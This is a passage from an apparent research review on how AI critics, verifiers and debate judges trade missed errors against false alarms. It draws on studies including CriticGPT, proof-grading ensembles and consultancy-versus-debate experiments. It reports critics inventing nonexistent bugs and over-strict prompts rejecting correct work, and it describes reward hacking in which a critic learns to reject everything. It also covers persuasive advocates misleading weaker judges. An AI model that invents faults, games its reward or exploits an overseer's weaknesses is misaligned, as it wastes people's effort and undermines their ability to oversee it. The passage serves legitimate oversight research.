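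Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 false alarms. The most common, at 48%, was faulty logic, often without an example that anyone could check. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the description, 13% a supposed error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and 12% a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the false alarms described nonexistent failures, which take longer to dismiss than minor complaints.

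Even when the critics correctly rejected code, they often misidentified the kind of bug. When GPT-4o rejected buggy code under the full prompt, its explanation matched the symptom, such as a wrong output, at least 95% of the time, but it matched the kind of bug only 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the benchmark. GPT-4o also judged the matches, so these figures are approximate.

Unlike a written complaint, a proposed repair can be run as code. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the model's repair on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both programs pass and behave alike, the repair was unnecessary and the filter withdraws the flag. It also withdraws the flag if the original passes and the repair fails. If only the repair passes, the flag stands. If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests and has the model judge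 again, up to twice.

Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false alarms from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, while misses rose by at most 2.5 percentage points on any benchmark. Claude's sensitivity (d') on MBPP rose from about 1.3 to 2.2, and this gain came from evidence that the critic did not have. Most developers could expect a smaller gain, because the benchmark's tests come close to defining which programs are correct. Anyone who already had such tests could run them on the original code and would not need the critic.

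### Prompts tuned to catch errors in proofs

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language can't be checked by running tests. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge proofs of Olympiad-level problems that language models had written and human experts had graded. One of their three initial general grading prompts required a strict check of every step. It made the models reject many more correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model going step by step may miss how a later part of a proof resolves what looks like a gap.

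The smaller models' miss rates were on average 13 points higher than those of the two frontier models, while their false-alarm rates were about the same. Small models sometimes repeated a proof's flawed reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing argument themselves and passed the proof as if the argument had been there.

To counter this, Naik and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code, write prompts that would expose more errors. It revised the prompts using 140 flawed proofs, aiming for a set in which at least one prompt would lead the model GPT-OSS-120B to the error in each proof. A finding counted only if it matched the error that another model, GPT-5 Mini, had identified with the help of a reference solution, so invented faults did not count. The search produced 12 prompts that together exposed 137 of the 140 errors.

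Some of these prompts are openly adversarial. "Extreme Skeptic" makes "incorrect" the default verdict and tells the model to reject a proof if it doubts any step. "Proof Repair" uses the small models' habit of filling gaps by telling the model to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair would require specific changes.

But the search did not penalize prompts for rejecting correct proofs. When Naik and colleagues ran the prompts on 1,000 proofs, individual prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of the correct ones. Prompts that presumed a proof was flawed also missed errors. Extreme Skeptic, the strictest of the 12, identified the right error in only 108 of the 140 flawed proofs. The prompts did well as a set because they exposed different errors, and some pairs disagreed on about half of the proofs.

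Naik and colleagues then ran a second search that optimised for balanced accuracy, counting 60 correct proofs as well as the 140 flawed ones. It produced an ensemble of 12 calls to the model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones. The ensemble passes a proof if at least eight calls approve it. The new sceptical prompt still tells the model to try hard to find a reason to reject the proof, but it excludes nitpicks and gaps that a reader could easily fill.

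With this ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B had false-alarm and miss rates of 14% each on the 1,000 proofs, which gives a d' of about 2.2 and a c of zero. Both rates were lower than with a single general prompt, so sensitivity improved here. The ensemble also did better than running the best single prompt 12 times or merging the 12 prompts into one.

### CriticGPT and its dial

Developers met the same trade-off when they trained critics. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described them, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored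 highly.

Contractors recorded whether each critique caught the known bug, whether it missed any serious problem, and whether it contained an invented bug or a nitpick. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more spurious ones. Models that invented bugs more often were also better at catching real ones.

McAleese and colleagues turned this relationship into a dial with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. A CriticGPT critique consists of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment on what is wrong there. The search works as follows:

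1. Add the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to pick out some part of the code and comment on it. Generate four continuations.
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the sign that ends each critique, along with any last paragraph that contains no quotation. Add the opening marker again to force a further comment, and generate four continuations of each.
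4. Continue until there have been four rounds. The first yields 4 critiques and the other three yield 8 each, for a total of 28.
5. Out of all 28, choose the critique with the highest value of r + λh, where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a number that the developers set.

The last step adds λ to a critique's score for each passage it quotes. Suppose that one critique quotes three passages and scores 1.0 from the reward model, and a longer one quotes five and scores 0.7 because the reward model rates the extra comments as doubtful. The longer critique wins if λ is above 0.15, since its two extra passages then add more than the 0.3 difference in score. A high λ favours long critiques, which catch more faults but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used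 the setting that averaged four by default.

Adjusting the search trades thoroughness against precision, much as a change of criterion does. Training improved both. Without the search, CriticGPT caught more of the bugs that people had found in real ChatGPT code than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale did, and a larger share of its claims were true. Adding the search to ordinary ChatGPT made its critiques more thorough, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's.

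McAleese and colleagues plotted this curve for code that contained a known bug, so unlike a ROC curve, it doesn't show how often CriticGPT would flag correct code. A critique that finds the known bug and invents a second one does well on thoroughness and badly on precision. McAleese and colleagues also did not know which setting would be best for training other models, since testing each one would have meant repeating the feedback collection and training.

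### Steering a deployed reviewer

Programmers could switch off OpenAI's later code reviewer, so it had to be useful to them. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they let it miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many. By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

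They reasoned that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. With p for the probability that the comment is correct, S for the cost that a correct comment saves, V for the cost of checking it, and A for the harm done by a false alarm, the value of the comment is

pS − V − (1 − p)A.

This is positive when p is greater than (V + A)/(S + A). If V and A are both 1 and the bug's harm, S, is 10, the reviewer should report the bug when p is above about 18%. If S is only 3, the threshold rises to 50%. Even a correct remark about a typo in a private notebook may not be worth making.

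Developers can use written guidelines to set the reviewer's threshold for reporting bugs. The guidelines can range from telling it to report only severe bugs that it is sure about to telling it to report everything it can find. Changing them trades precision (the share of its comments that are right) against recall (the share of real bugs that it finds), as CriticGPT's λ does, but without a search or a reward model.

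GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole repository (all the code that a change belongs to), had both higher precision and higher recall than GPT-5. On an ordinary ROC curve, catching more flaws means accepting lower precision, so a gain in both is good evidence of greater sensitivity. Repository access accounts for part of the gain. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues let it read the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms. With that access, it could look up how the rest of the program used a function instead of guessing.

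The evidence from actual use is weaker. Programmers changed their code in response to 53% of the comments, but they can accept a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. Recall is also hard to measure, because the test used bugs that people had already confirmed.

Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite for checkers used in training, where they consider over-sensitivity acceptable. A false alarm there doesn't interrupt a programmer, but a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may become too cautious or adopt an odd style, so they train the two kinds of reviewer separately.

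### How the reward creates the lean

A critic can become biased towards finding faults even if nobody tells it to be strict. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a model to criticise solutions to mathematics problems and finish with "True" or "False", and rewarded it when this verdict was right. In one run, about 75% of the solutions in the training data were wrong, and the model soon drifted towards answering "False" to everything.

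Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits the reward instead of learning the task. It is also what the reward favours in a model that discriminates poorly. With a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, the average reward is the model's accuracy. In the equal-spread model, and with b for the share of flawed items, accuracy is highest at

c = ln((1 − b)/b)/d'.

With b at 0.75, the numerator is −1.1. A critic with a d' of 2 does best at a c of −0.55, where it flags 94% of the wrong solutions and 33% of the right ones. A critic with a d' of 0.5 does best at a c of −2.2, where it flags 99% of the wrong solutions and 97% of the right ones. Early in training, when the critic can hardly tell right solutions from wrong ones, flagging everything is therefore close to the best it can do. But a critic that flags everything gives the training little to improve on.

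Yang and colleagues fixed the problem by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. With b at 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so the best criterion is zero however poor the critic is. Balancing removes the advantage of habitually favoring one verdict, but it doesn't make the critic neutral in every setting, because a threshold that suits an even mixture is too strict where flaws are rare.

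The same kind of reward can also correct excessive leniency. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and criticise each step as it went. After learning from examples, the model called only 4% of its final answers wrong, although 27% were. After reinforcement learning that included a reward for judging the final answer correctly, it called 21% wrong, although 29% were.

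| Training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 11% | 1% | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 21% | 4% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 43% | 10% | 1.08 | 0.7 |

The rates are averages over five benchmarks, so d' and c are approximate. The model caught almost four times as many of its wrong answers as before, but its d' barely changed. The main measure, the harmonic mean of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, rose from 20% to 56% mostly because the criterion moved. By the formula above, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy for a d' of 1.08 with 29% of answers wrong is 0.83, close to the model's final criterion. That may be partly a coincidence, because the training problems could have had a different share of wrong answers. On single steps, with GPT-5-mini supplying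 the correct labels, d' rose a little more, from 1.1 to 1.2.

Rewarding a critic for the right verdict does not check whether the faults it reports are real. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then scores the proof 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's, provided it used the required format. The verifier lost reward if it invented a fault in a perfect proof and lowered the score, but it could earn the full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if every fault it listed was imaginary.

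Yang and colleagues' training examples had a similar weakness. A model that could see the true solution wrote the critiques, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. They checked two samples of 30 critiques by hand and still found mistaken criticism in 20% to 23% of them.

Shao and colleagues' remedy was a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Experts first graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. The verifier's reward then became

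R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required form, R_score measures the closeness of the score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. Because the terms multiply, the right score with a worthless analysis earns nothing.

The average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The verifier gave better reasons but was no better at separating sound proofs from flawed ones. This would be expected if most of the invented faults were in proofs that deserved a low score anyway. The improvement is somewhat uncertain, because the meta-verifier that graded the analyses had also supplied the reward, and the verifier may have learned to write analyses that get high grades without being better.

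Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to label new proofs for training. They ran the verifier several times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. An analysis counted only if most of these checks confirmed it. Running the verifier several times raises the chance of catching a real error, and the checks remove some of the invented ones. They found that it is easier for a model to check a reported fault than to find one.

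### Who receives the criticism

If checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, a critic that invents faults may do little harm, because whoever receives its report can reject them. But if the recipient is a language model, it may give up a correct answer merely because someone objects to it.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained this side of the exchange. A model answered a scientific question, received a challenge, a neutral request to check its work, or a message of support, and then answered again. None of these messages contained any information about the right answer. With S₀ = 1 if the first answer was correct, S₁ = 1 if the second was, and 0 otherwise, the reward has four parts:

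R = 1.0 × [S₀ = 0 and S₁ = 1] + 0.6 × [S₀ = 1 and S₁ = 1] − 1.0 × [S₀ = 1 and S₁ = 0] − 0.1 × [S₀ = 0 and S₁ = 0].

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The model gets the largest reward for correcting an error and a smaller one for keeping a correct answer. It gets a large penalty for abandoning a correct answer and only a small one for staying wrong, which may just mean that the question was too hard.

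These weights favour keeping the first answer. Suppose the model thinks its first answer is wrong with probability q, and revising a wrong answer would correct it. Revising gains 1.1 if the first answer was wrong (1.0 instead of −0.1) and loses 1.6 if it was right (−1.0 instead of 0.6). Revising therefore raises the expected reward only when 1.1q > 1.6(1 − q), or when q is above 59%. With a simple reward for a correct final answer, the threshold would be 50%.

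Before training, the exchange turned 2.8% of all answers from wrong to right and 2.7% from right to wrong, for a model with 9 billion parameters and averaged over three benchmarks. Rewarding only the final answer raised these figures to 3.9% and 3.7%, so the model changed its answer more often but was no better at choosing when to do so. With the four-part reward and extra weight on the second answer, the figures were 8.1% and 1.7%, which means the model had become better at choosing when to change its answer. The complete system reached 13.5% and 4.6%, but not all of its improvement comes from the reward, because it included another trained model that reasoned about the question again before settling the answer.

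People who received CriticGPT's reports also filtered out some of its errors, but not all. McAleese and colleagues asked experienced contractors to review code, starting from a critique written by CriticGPT. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. Their finished reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT alone could not be tuned to match their precision at the same level of thoroughness. But their reviews still contained more spurious claims than those of unassisted people.

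Checking a critic's reports also takes time, and there may be many of them. In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of supposedly flawless answers to a similar degree. The critic was therefore useful for deciding where to look, but in about three-quarters of the cases it reported, the reviewer found no problem that serious. The 24% may also include cases where a plausible but mistaken critique persuaded the reviewer, since there was no independent record of which answers were flawed.

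The check is least reliable on the problems where people most need help. In another experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. A critic's general readiness to object doesn't help with this choice, because it counts against both solutions equally. Critiques can raise the score only by helping contractors tell the correct solution from the faulty one, and they made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues used an early critic without the search procedure, and suspect that the bugs were too subtle for it. They had sampled many solutions to find such deceptive failures, but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

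## One advocate or two debaters before a judge

A critic's report is useful only if its reader can tell real faults from invented ones. Experiments on consultancy and debate test this ability directly. One model (in consultancy) or two (in debate) argue about an answer before a judge, usually a weaker model or a person without the relevant knowledge, and researchers measure how often the judge is right.

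### Who picks the side, and what the judge sees

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In the original form, researchers assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. In debate, a second model may or must oppose the first.

| Protocol | Who picks the side | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The researchers | The question, two possible answers and an argument for one of them |
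| Open consultancy | The consultant | An answer and the consultant's argument for it |
| Debate with assigned sides | The researchers | The question, two possible answers and an argument for each |
| Proposer-critic debate | Each model | The task, the proposer's answer, the critic's verdict on it (agree or disagree) and both models' arguments |

In some experiments the advocates can also read a source text that the judge can't.

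When a single advocate argues before a judge, the advocate's position can serve as the work under review. Accepting a wrong position then counts as a miss, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. Debate with assigned sides has no single position under review, and most studies of it report only accuracy.

### The consultant who must argue for a wrong answer

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in every role. The judges answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. The advocates, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story and show the judge short quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single advocate defended one answer. They accepted 40% of the wrong answers that consultants defended. If consultants defended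 right and wrong answers equally often, the overall accuracy implies that judges rejected only about 12% of the right ones.

When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78% against 80% accuracy), and judges in consultancy now erred towards rejecting answers. They accepted only 13% of wrong answers but rejected 26% of right ones. GPT-4 argued poorly for false answers, and a judge who caught it lying knew that its answer was wrong. Judges who caught no lie could still suspect one and reject a right answer. How lenient a judge is in consultancy therefore depends partly on how well the consultant can defend a false answer.

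Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as advocates on questions from the same collection, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, summarise the consultancy result as judges agreeing more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

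*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the judge could not see the source text, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped the intermediate judges little or not at all, and on text questions Gemini 1.5 Pro judged worse after a debate than without one.

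Debate's advantage over consultancy may not mean much if consultancy is an artificially weak baseline. In consultancy, the model is told to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, which nobody does in ordinary use. Michael and colleagues chose this design to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns to sound right. The design also gives the judge the same even odds as in debate.

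Letting a consultant choose its side can raise a judge's accuracy without making the judge any better at telling right positions from wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right positions and 60% of wrong ones. If the consultant is assigned the right side half the time, the judge is correct 65% of the time. If the consultant picks its own side and is right 84% of the time, as Kenton and colleagues' model was on text questions with no hidden source, the same judge is correct 82% of the time. The judge's accuracy rises only because fewer of the positions it hears are wrong. It would be correct 84% of the time if it accepted every position the consultant chose.

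The objection therefore applies more to accuracy than to the error rates. But the error rates may differ too, because when a model chooses a wrong answer, it has itself been fooled. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did about equally well with assigned and chosen positions when the position was right, but did worse with chosen positions when it was wrong. They suggest that the questions on which the model chose wrongly were harder. The consultant may also have argued better for what it believed. Freedom to choose can't explain the difference, because the open consultancy results came from assigned sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. So forcing a consultant to defend wrong answers makes judges' accuracy look worse than it would be in use, but may make their miss rate look better.

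Kenton and colleagues also introduced open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. In open consultancy, they report, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen a right or a wrong answer. Taken literally, this means a d' of zero. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones, though part of this change may reflect a shift in the judges' criterion. Overall accuracy did not improve because the advocate had chosen correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, so a small rise in false alarms could offset a large fall in misses.

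### A critic that may agree

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the models chose which positions to defend. The same model served as both proposer and critic: the proposer wrote an answer, and the critic decided whether to agree with it. In the code experiments, the instructions described a collaborative review that both the proposer and the critic could win. The critic would lose if it objected to an answer that the judge found correct.

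The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy it also read the proposer's defence, and in debate it read arguments from both models.

Elasky and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all answers. From consultancy to debate, misses fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all answers for the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. These are falls of 7.3, 10.0 and 9.2 percentage points. Dividing by the share of answers that were wrong, between 26% and 40%, gives the miss rates. The table shows each change from consultancy to debate, with d' and c calculated from the rates:

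| Debaters, then judge | Task | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 61% to 33% | 5% to 5% | 1.4 to 2.1 | 1.0 to 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 49% to 22% | 1% to 0% | 2.1 to 3.2 | 1.0 to 0.9 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70% to 47% | 4% to 1% | 1.1 to 2.1 | 1.1 to 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 42% to 42% | 7% to 5% | 1.7 to 1.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
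| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 38% to 43% | 16% to 12% | 1.3 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The rates are approximate because the share of wrong answers comes from the debate runs, which did not always cover the same answers as the consultancy runs. Still, the first three rows differ from most of the results for strict prompts. In these rows, misses fell by a third or more without a rise in false alarms, and d' rose by 0.7 to 1.1, meaning the judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Macro-F1, the study's main measure, rose by 14.0 to 15.7 points on these pairings. On the other two pairings it changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

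Consultancy is one baseline for debate, and another is a judge who sees the answer without any argument. Judging this way, Opus 4.5 missed 40% of wrong answers and rejected 35% of right ones. Hearing the proposer's defence changed these rates to 70% and 4%, and adding the critic brought them to 47% and 1%. Compared with judging alone, debate removed nearly all of this judge's false alarms but did not reduce its misses. Gemini 3 Flash also became more lenient after hearing only the proposer, with c rising from 0.3 to 1.0, but it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d' rising from 1.3 to 2.1. An explanation can help a judge recognise a correct rule, but it can also make a wrong one look plausible.

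The gain from debate on code also depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to test the program independently. Some judges responded by inventing bugs in correct code that both debaters had approved. When Elasky and colleagues removed the sceptical passages, Qwen3.5-35B did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it returned more malformed verdicts.

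More argument from the same side did not produce the benefit. In a preliminary test on code, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. Macro-F1 did not change reliably for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

### Claims to check and testimony to summarise

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks what the critic says.

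The critic met the first condition in the three pairings that improved. In the other two, its macro-F1 was slightly below the judge's for gpt-oss and 0.7 points above it for the smaller Qwen pairing. The debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough for improvement.

On the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 in debate came within three points of the critic's. The critic's own verdicts would therefore have served about as well, but developers use a judge because they may not trust the stronger model. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate. When they also used the simpler prompt, the gain was only 1.9 points, which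 could have been chance.

The second condition concerns how the judge uses an objection. The judge can check the objection by working through the code or the puzzle to see whether the alleged fault occurs, or it can just summarise what each side said and pick the more convincing account.

One program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have a given total of subtree sizes. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. Qwen3.5-35B accepted the program after tracing the supplied examples and one easy case. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, tried a new input and flagged the program. Another program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic named that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table that wrongly gave the program a special rule for zero,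 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' verdicts and record whether each judge had done its own checking. These are the shares of correct verdicts that involved such checking:

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
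| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges checked less once a critic had spoken. No person verified the ratings, but a drop from 67% to 16% is too large for a moderately unreliable rater to explain. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because both failed in the same two pairings. Testing a careful judge with a poor critic, or a careless judge with a good one, would separate their effects.

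Rebuttals did little to improve the judges' verdicts. On the three successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions, with no reliable difference in macro-F1. Rebuttals did change Qwen3-4B's verdicts, turning 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way. Its miss rate rose from 32% to 43% and its false-alarm rate fell from 17% to 12%, but d' stayed at about 1.4, so the judge became more lenient without becoming more discerning. Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful in training debaters.

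The critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. They approved between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers and objected to between 1% and 16% of the right ones, so c was above zero for all five. The code reviewers that Jin and Chen asked for explanations and repairs tended to err the other way, by rejecting correct code, but the tasks and models differ too much to attribute this difference to the critics' freedom to agree. In most of the endorsements that Claude Opus reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within it. Critics invented objections more often on code than on puzzles, probably because it is easy to give a false but plausible account of what a program does to a judge that can't run it.

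In an earlier experiment by the same team, using Python tasks from BigCodeBench, judges endorsed 90% of wrong answers after a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty tasks and tests, and their automated review found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. In one task, the specification implied a series of ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that gave ten, and the judge's approval counted as an error.

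### People as judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong prior beliefs. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about it were true. In each session, a person gave a verdict before and after three rounds with one GPT-4o advocate (consultancy) or two (debate). There were 448 sessions of each kind. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, in which the advocate's side was assigned, lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

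Despite the small overall change under consultancy, the errors shifted substantially. Before the sessions, people disagreed with 61% of the wrong positions that the consultant would go on to defend and 38% of the right ones. Afterwards, they rejected 37% of the wrong positions and 16% of the right ones, so their miss rate rose from 39% to 63% and their false-alarm rate fell by more than half. The consultant made people more willing to accept its position but hardly better at judging whether it was right. In signal detection terms, the criterion (c) rose from zero to about 0.7, while sensitivity (d') barely changed, from 0.6 to 0.7.

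In a debate, the judge chooses between two positions instead of accepting or rejecting one, but we can pick a debater at random and record whether the judge sided against it. By symmetry, response bias (c) is then zero, and discrimination (d') can be calculated from accuracy alone. Debate improved discrimination, with d' rising from about 0.7 to 1.05. The advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. For sceptical people, the gap was 4.7 points and could have been chance.

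In that experiment, a person who always deferred to the consultant would have been right only about half the time. Recchia and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which people know that the model is usually right. They gave 192 participants four questions each, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, chosen so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. All participants could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

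Reading both arguments had no reliable effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. Always accepting the model's direct answers would have scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that participants who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and saw no matching loss on the others. That would be a gain in sensitivity. But these participants also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the study found no reliable sign that they held back more when it was wrong than when it was right, so general caution could explain part of the result.

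In a second study, 106 freelancers checked a model's chosen answers through online research, and half also received questions from the same model to guide their research. The guided group scored 73% and the other group 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong.

### Assigned sides in error detection

Debate with assigned sides produces misses and false alarms when the question is whether a piece of work contains an error. One debater must argue that it does and the other that it doesn't. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this setup on GPT-4's responses to three tasks. In one task, GPT-4 had to write a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements, and 87 of its 140 responses contained errors.

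Their main measure, F2, combines precision and hit rate, giving more weight to hit rate. Assigned-side debate usually scored far lower on it than a single model. But 62% of the responses were flawed, so an overseer that flagged everything would score about 89, above the average of every automated method in their main comparison. A lower F2 may therefore mean only that the overseer flags responses less readily.

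The published F1 and F2 scores are enough to recover both error rates. These are the results for the mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in every debate:

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 98% | 83% | 1.0 | −1.4 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 85% | 28% | 1.6 | −0.2 | 85 |
| Assigned sides, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 64% | 53% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 65 |
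| Assigned sides, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 34% | 8% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 39 |
| Collaborative, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 91% | 1.3 | −1.9 | 90 |

The debate with Llama made the judge worse at telling flawed responses from sound ones. In the debate with DeepSeek-R1, d' was the same as for GPT-4o-mini alone, but F2 was 50 points lower because the judge went from flagging nearly everything to flagging little. A likely reason is that one debater always had to defend the work, so even badly flawed responses came with an argument for passing them. DeepSeek-R1 alone still did better than either debate.

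Chen, Niu and colleagues propose the collaborative protocol in the last row as an alternative. Its debaters also defend opposite answers, but they must concede valid points and admit possible weaknesses. They debate only when their initial verdicts differ. The protocol had the best average F2 for most pairs of models. On these mathematics problems, though, it flagged 135 of the 140 responses, catching two more errors than GPT-4o-mini alone and raising four more false alarms.

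Chen, Niu and colleagues also argue from game theory that competition is the wrong incentive. Because each debater is rewarded only for winning, the game has an equilibrium in which their arguments carry no information about the truth. Neither debater gains by changing strategy, and the judge does no better than without the arguments. This shows that competition does not guarantee an improvement, but not that it prevents one. Their proof that collaboration does better compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate, so the ranking follows largely from the definitions.

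### What an assigned side changes

When a critic is free to agree, its decision to object gives the judge information. In Elasky and colleagues' larger Qwen pairing, the critic objected to 73% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and 85% of its objections were justified. An opponent with an assigned side objects whether the answer is right or wrong, so the judge has to rely entirely on the content of the objection.

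An assigned opponent can't approve a flawed answer. The Qwen critic approved 27% of the wrong answers, and on those the judge saw two models agree. A critic that had to object would have needed to look for a fault in each of them, and might have found some. It would also have had to argue against every right answer, and those made up 74% of all answers. Whether assigning the role helps depends on the judge. One that checks claims could dismiss the invented faults and keep the real ones, while one that summarises what the models say would probably raise more false alarms, miss more flaws, or both.

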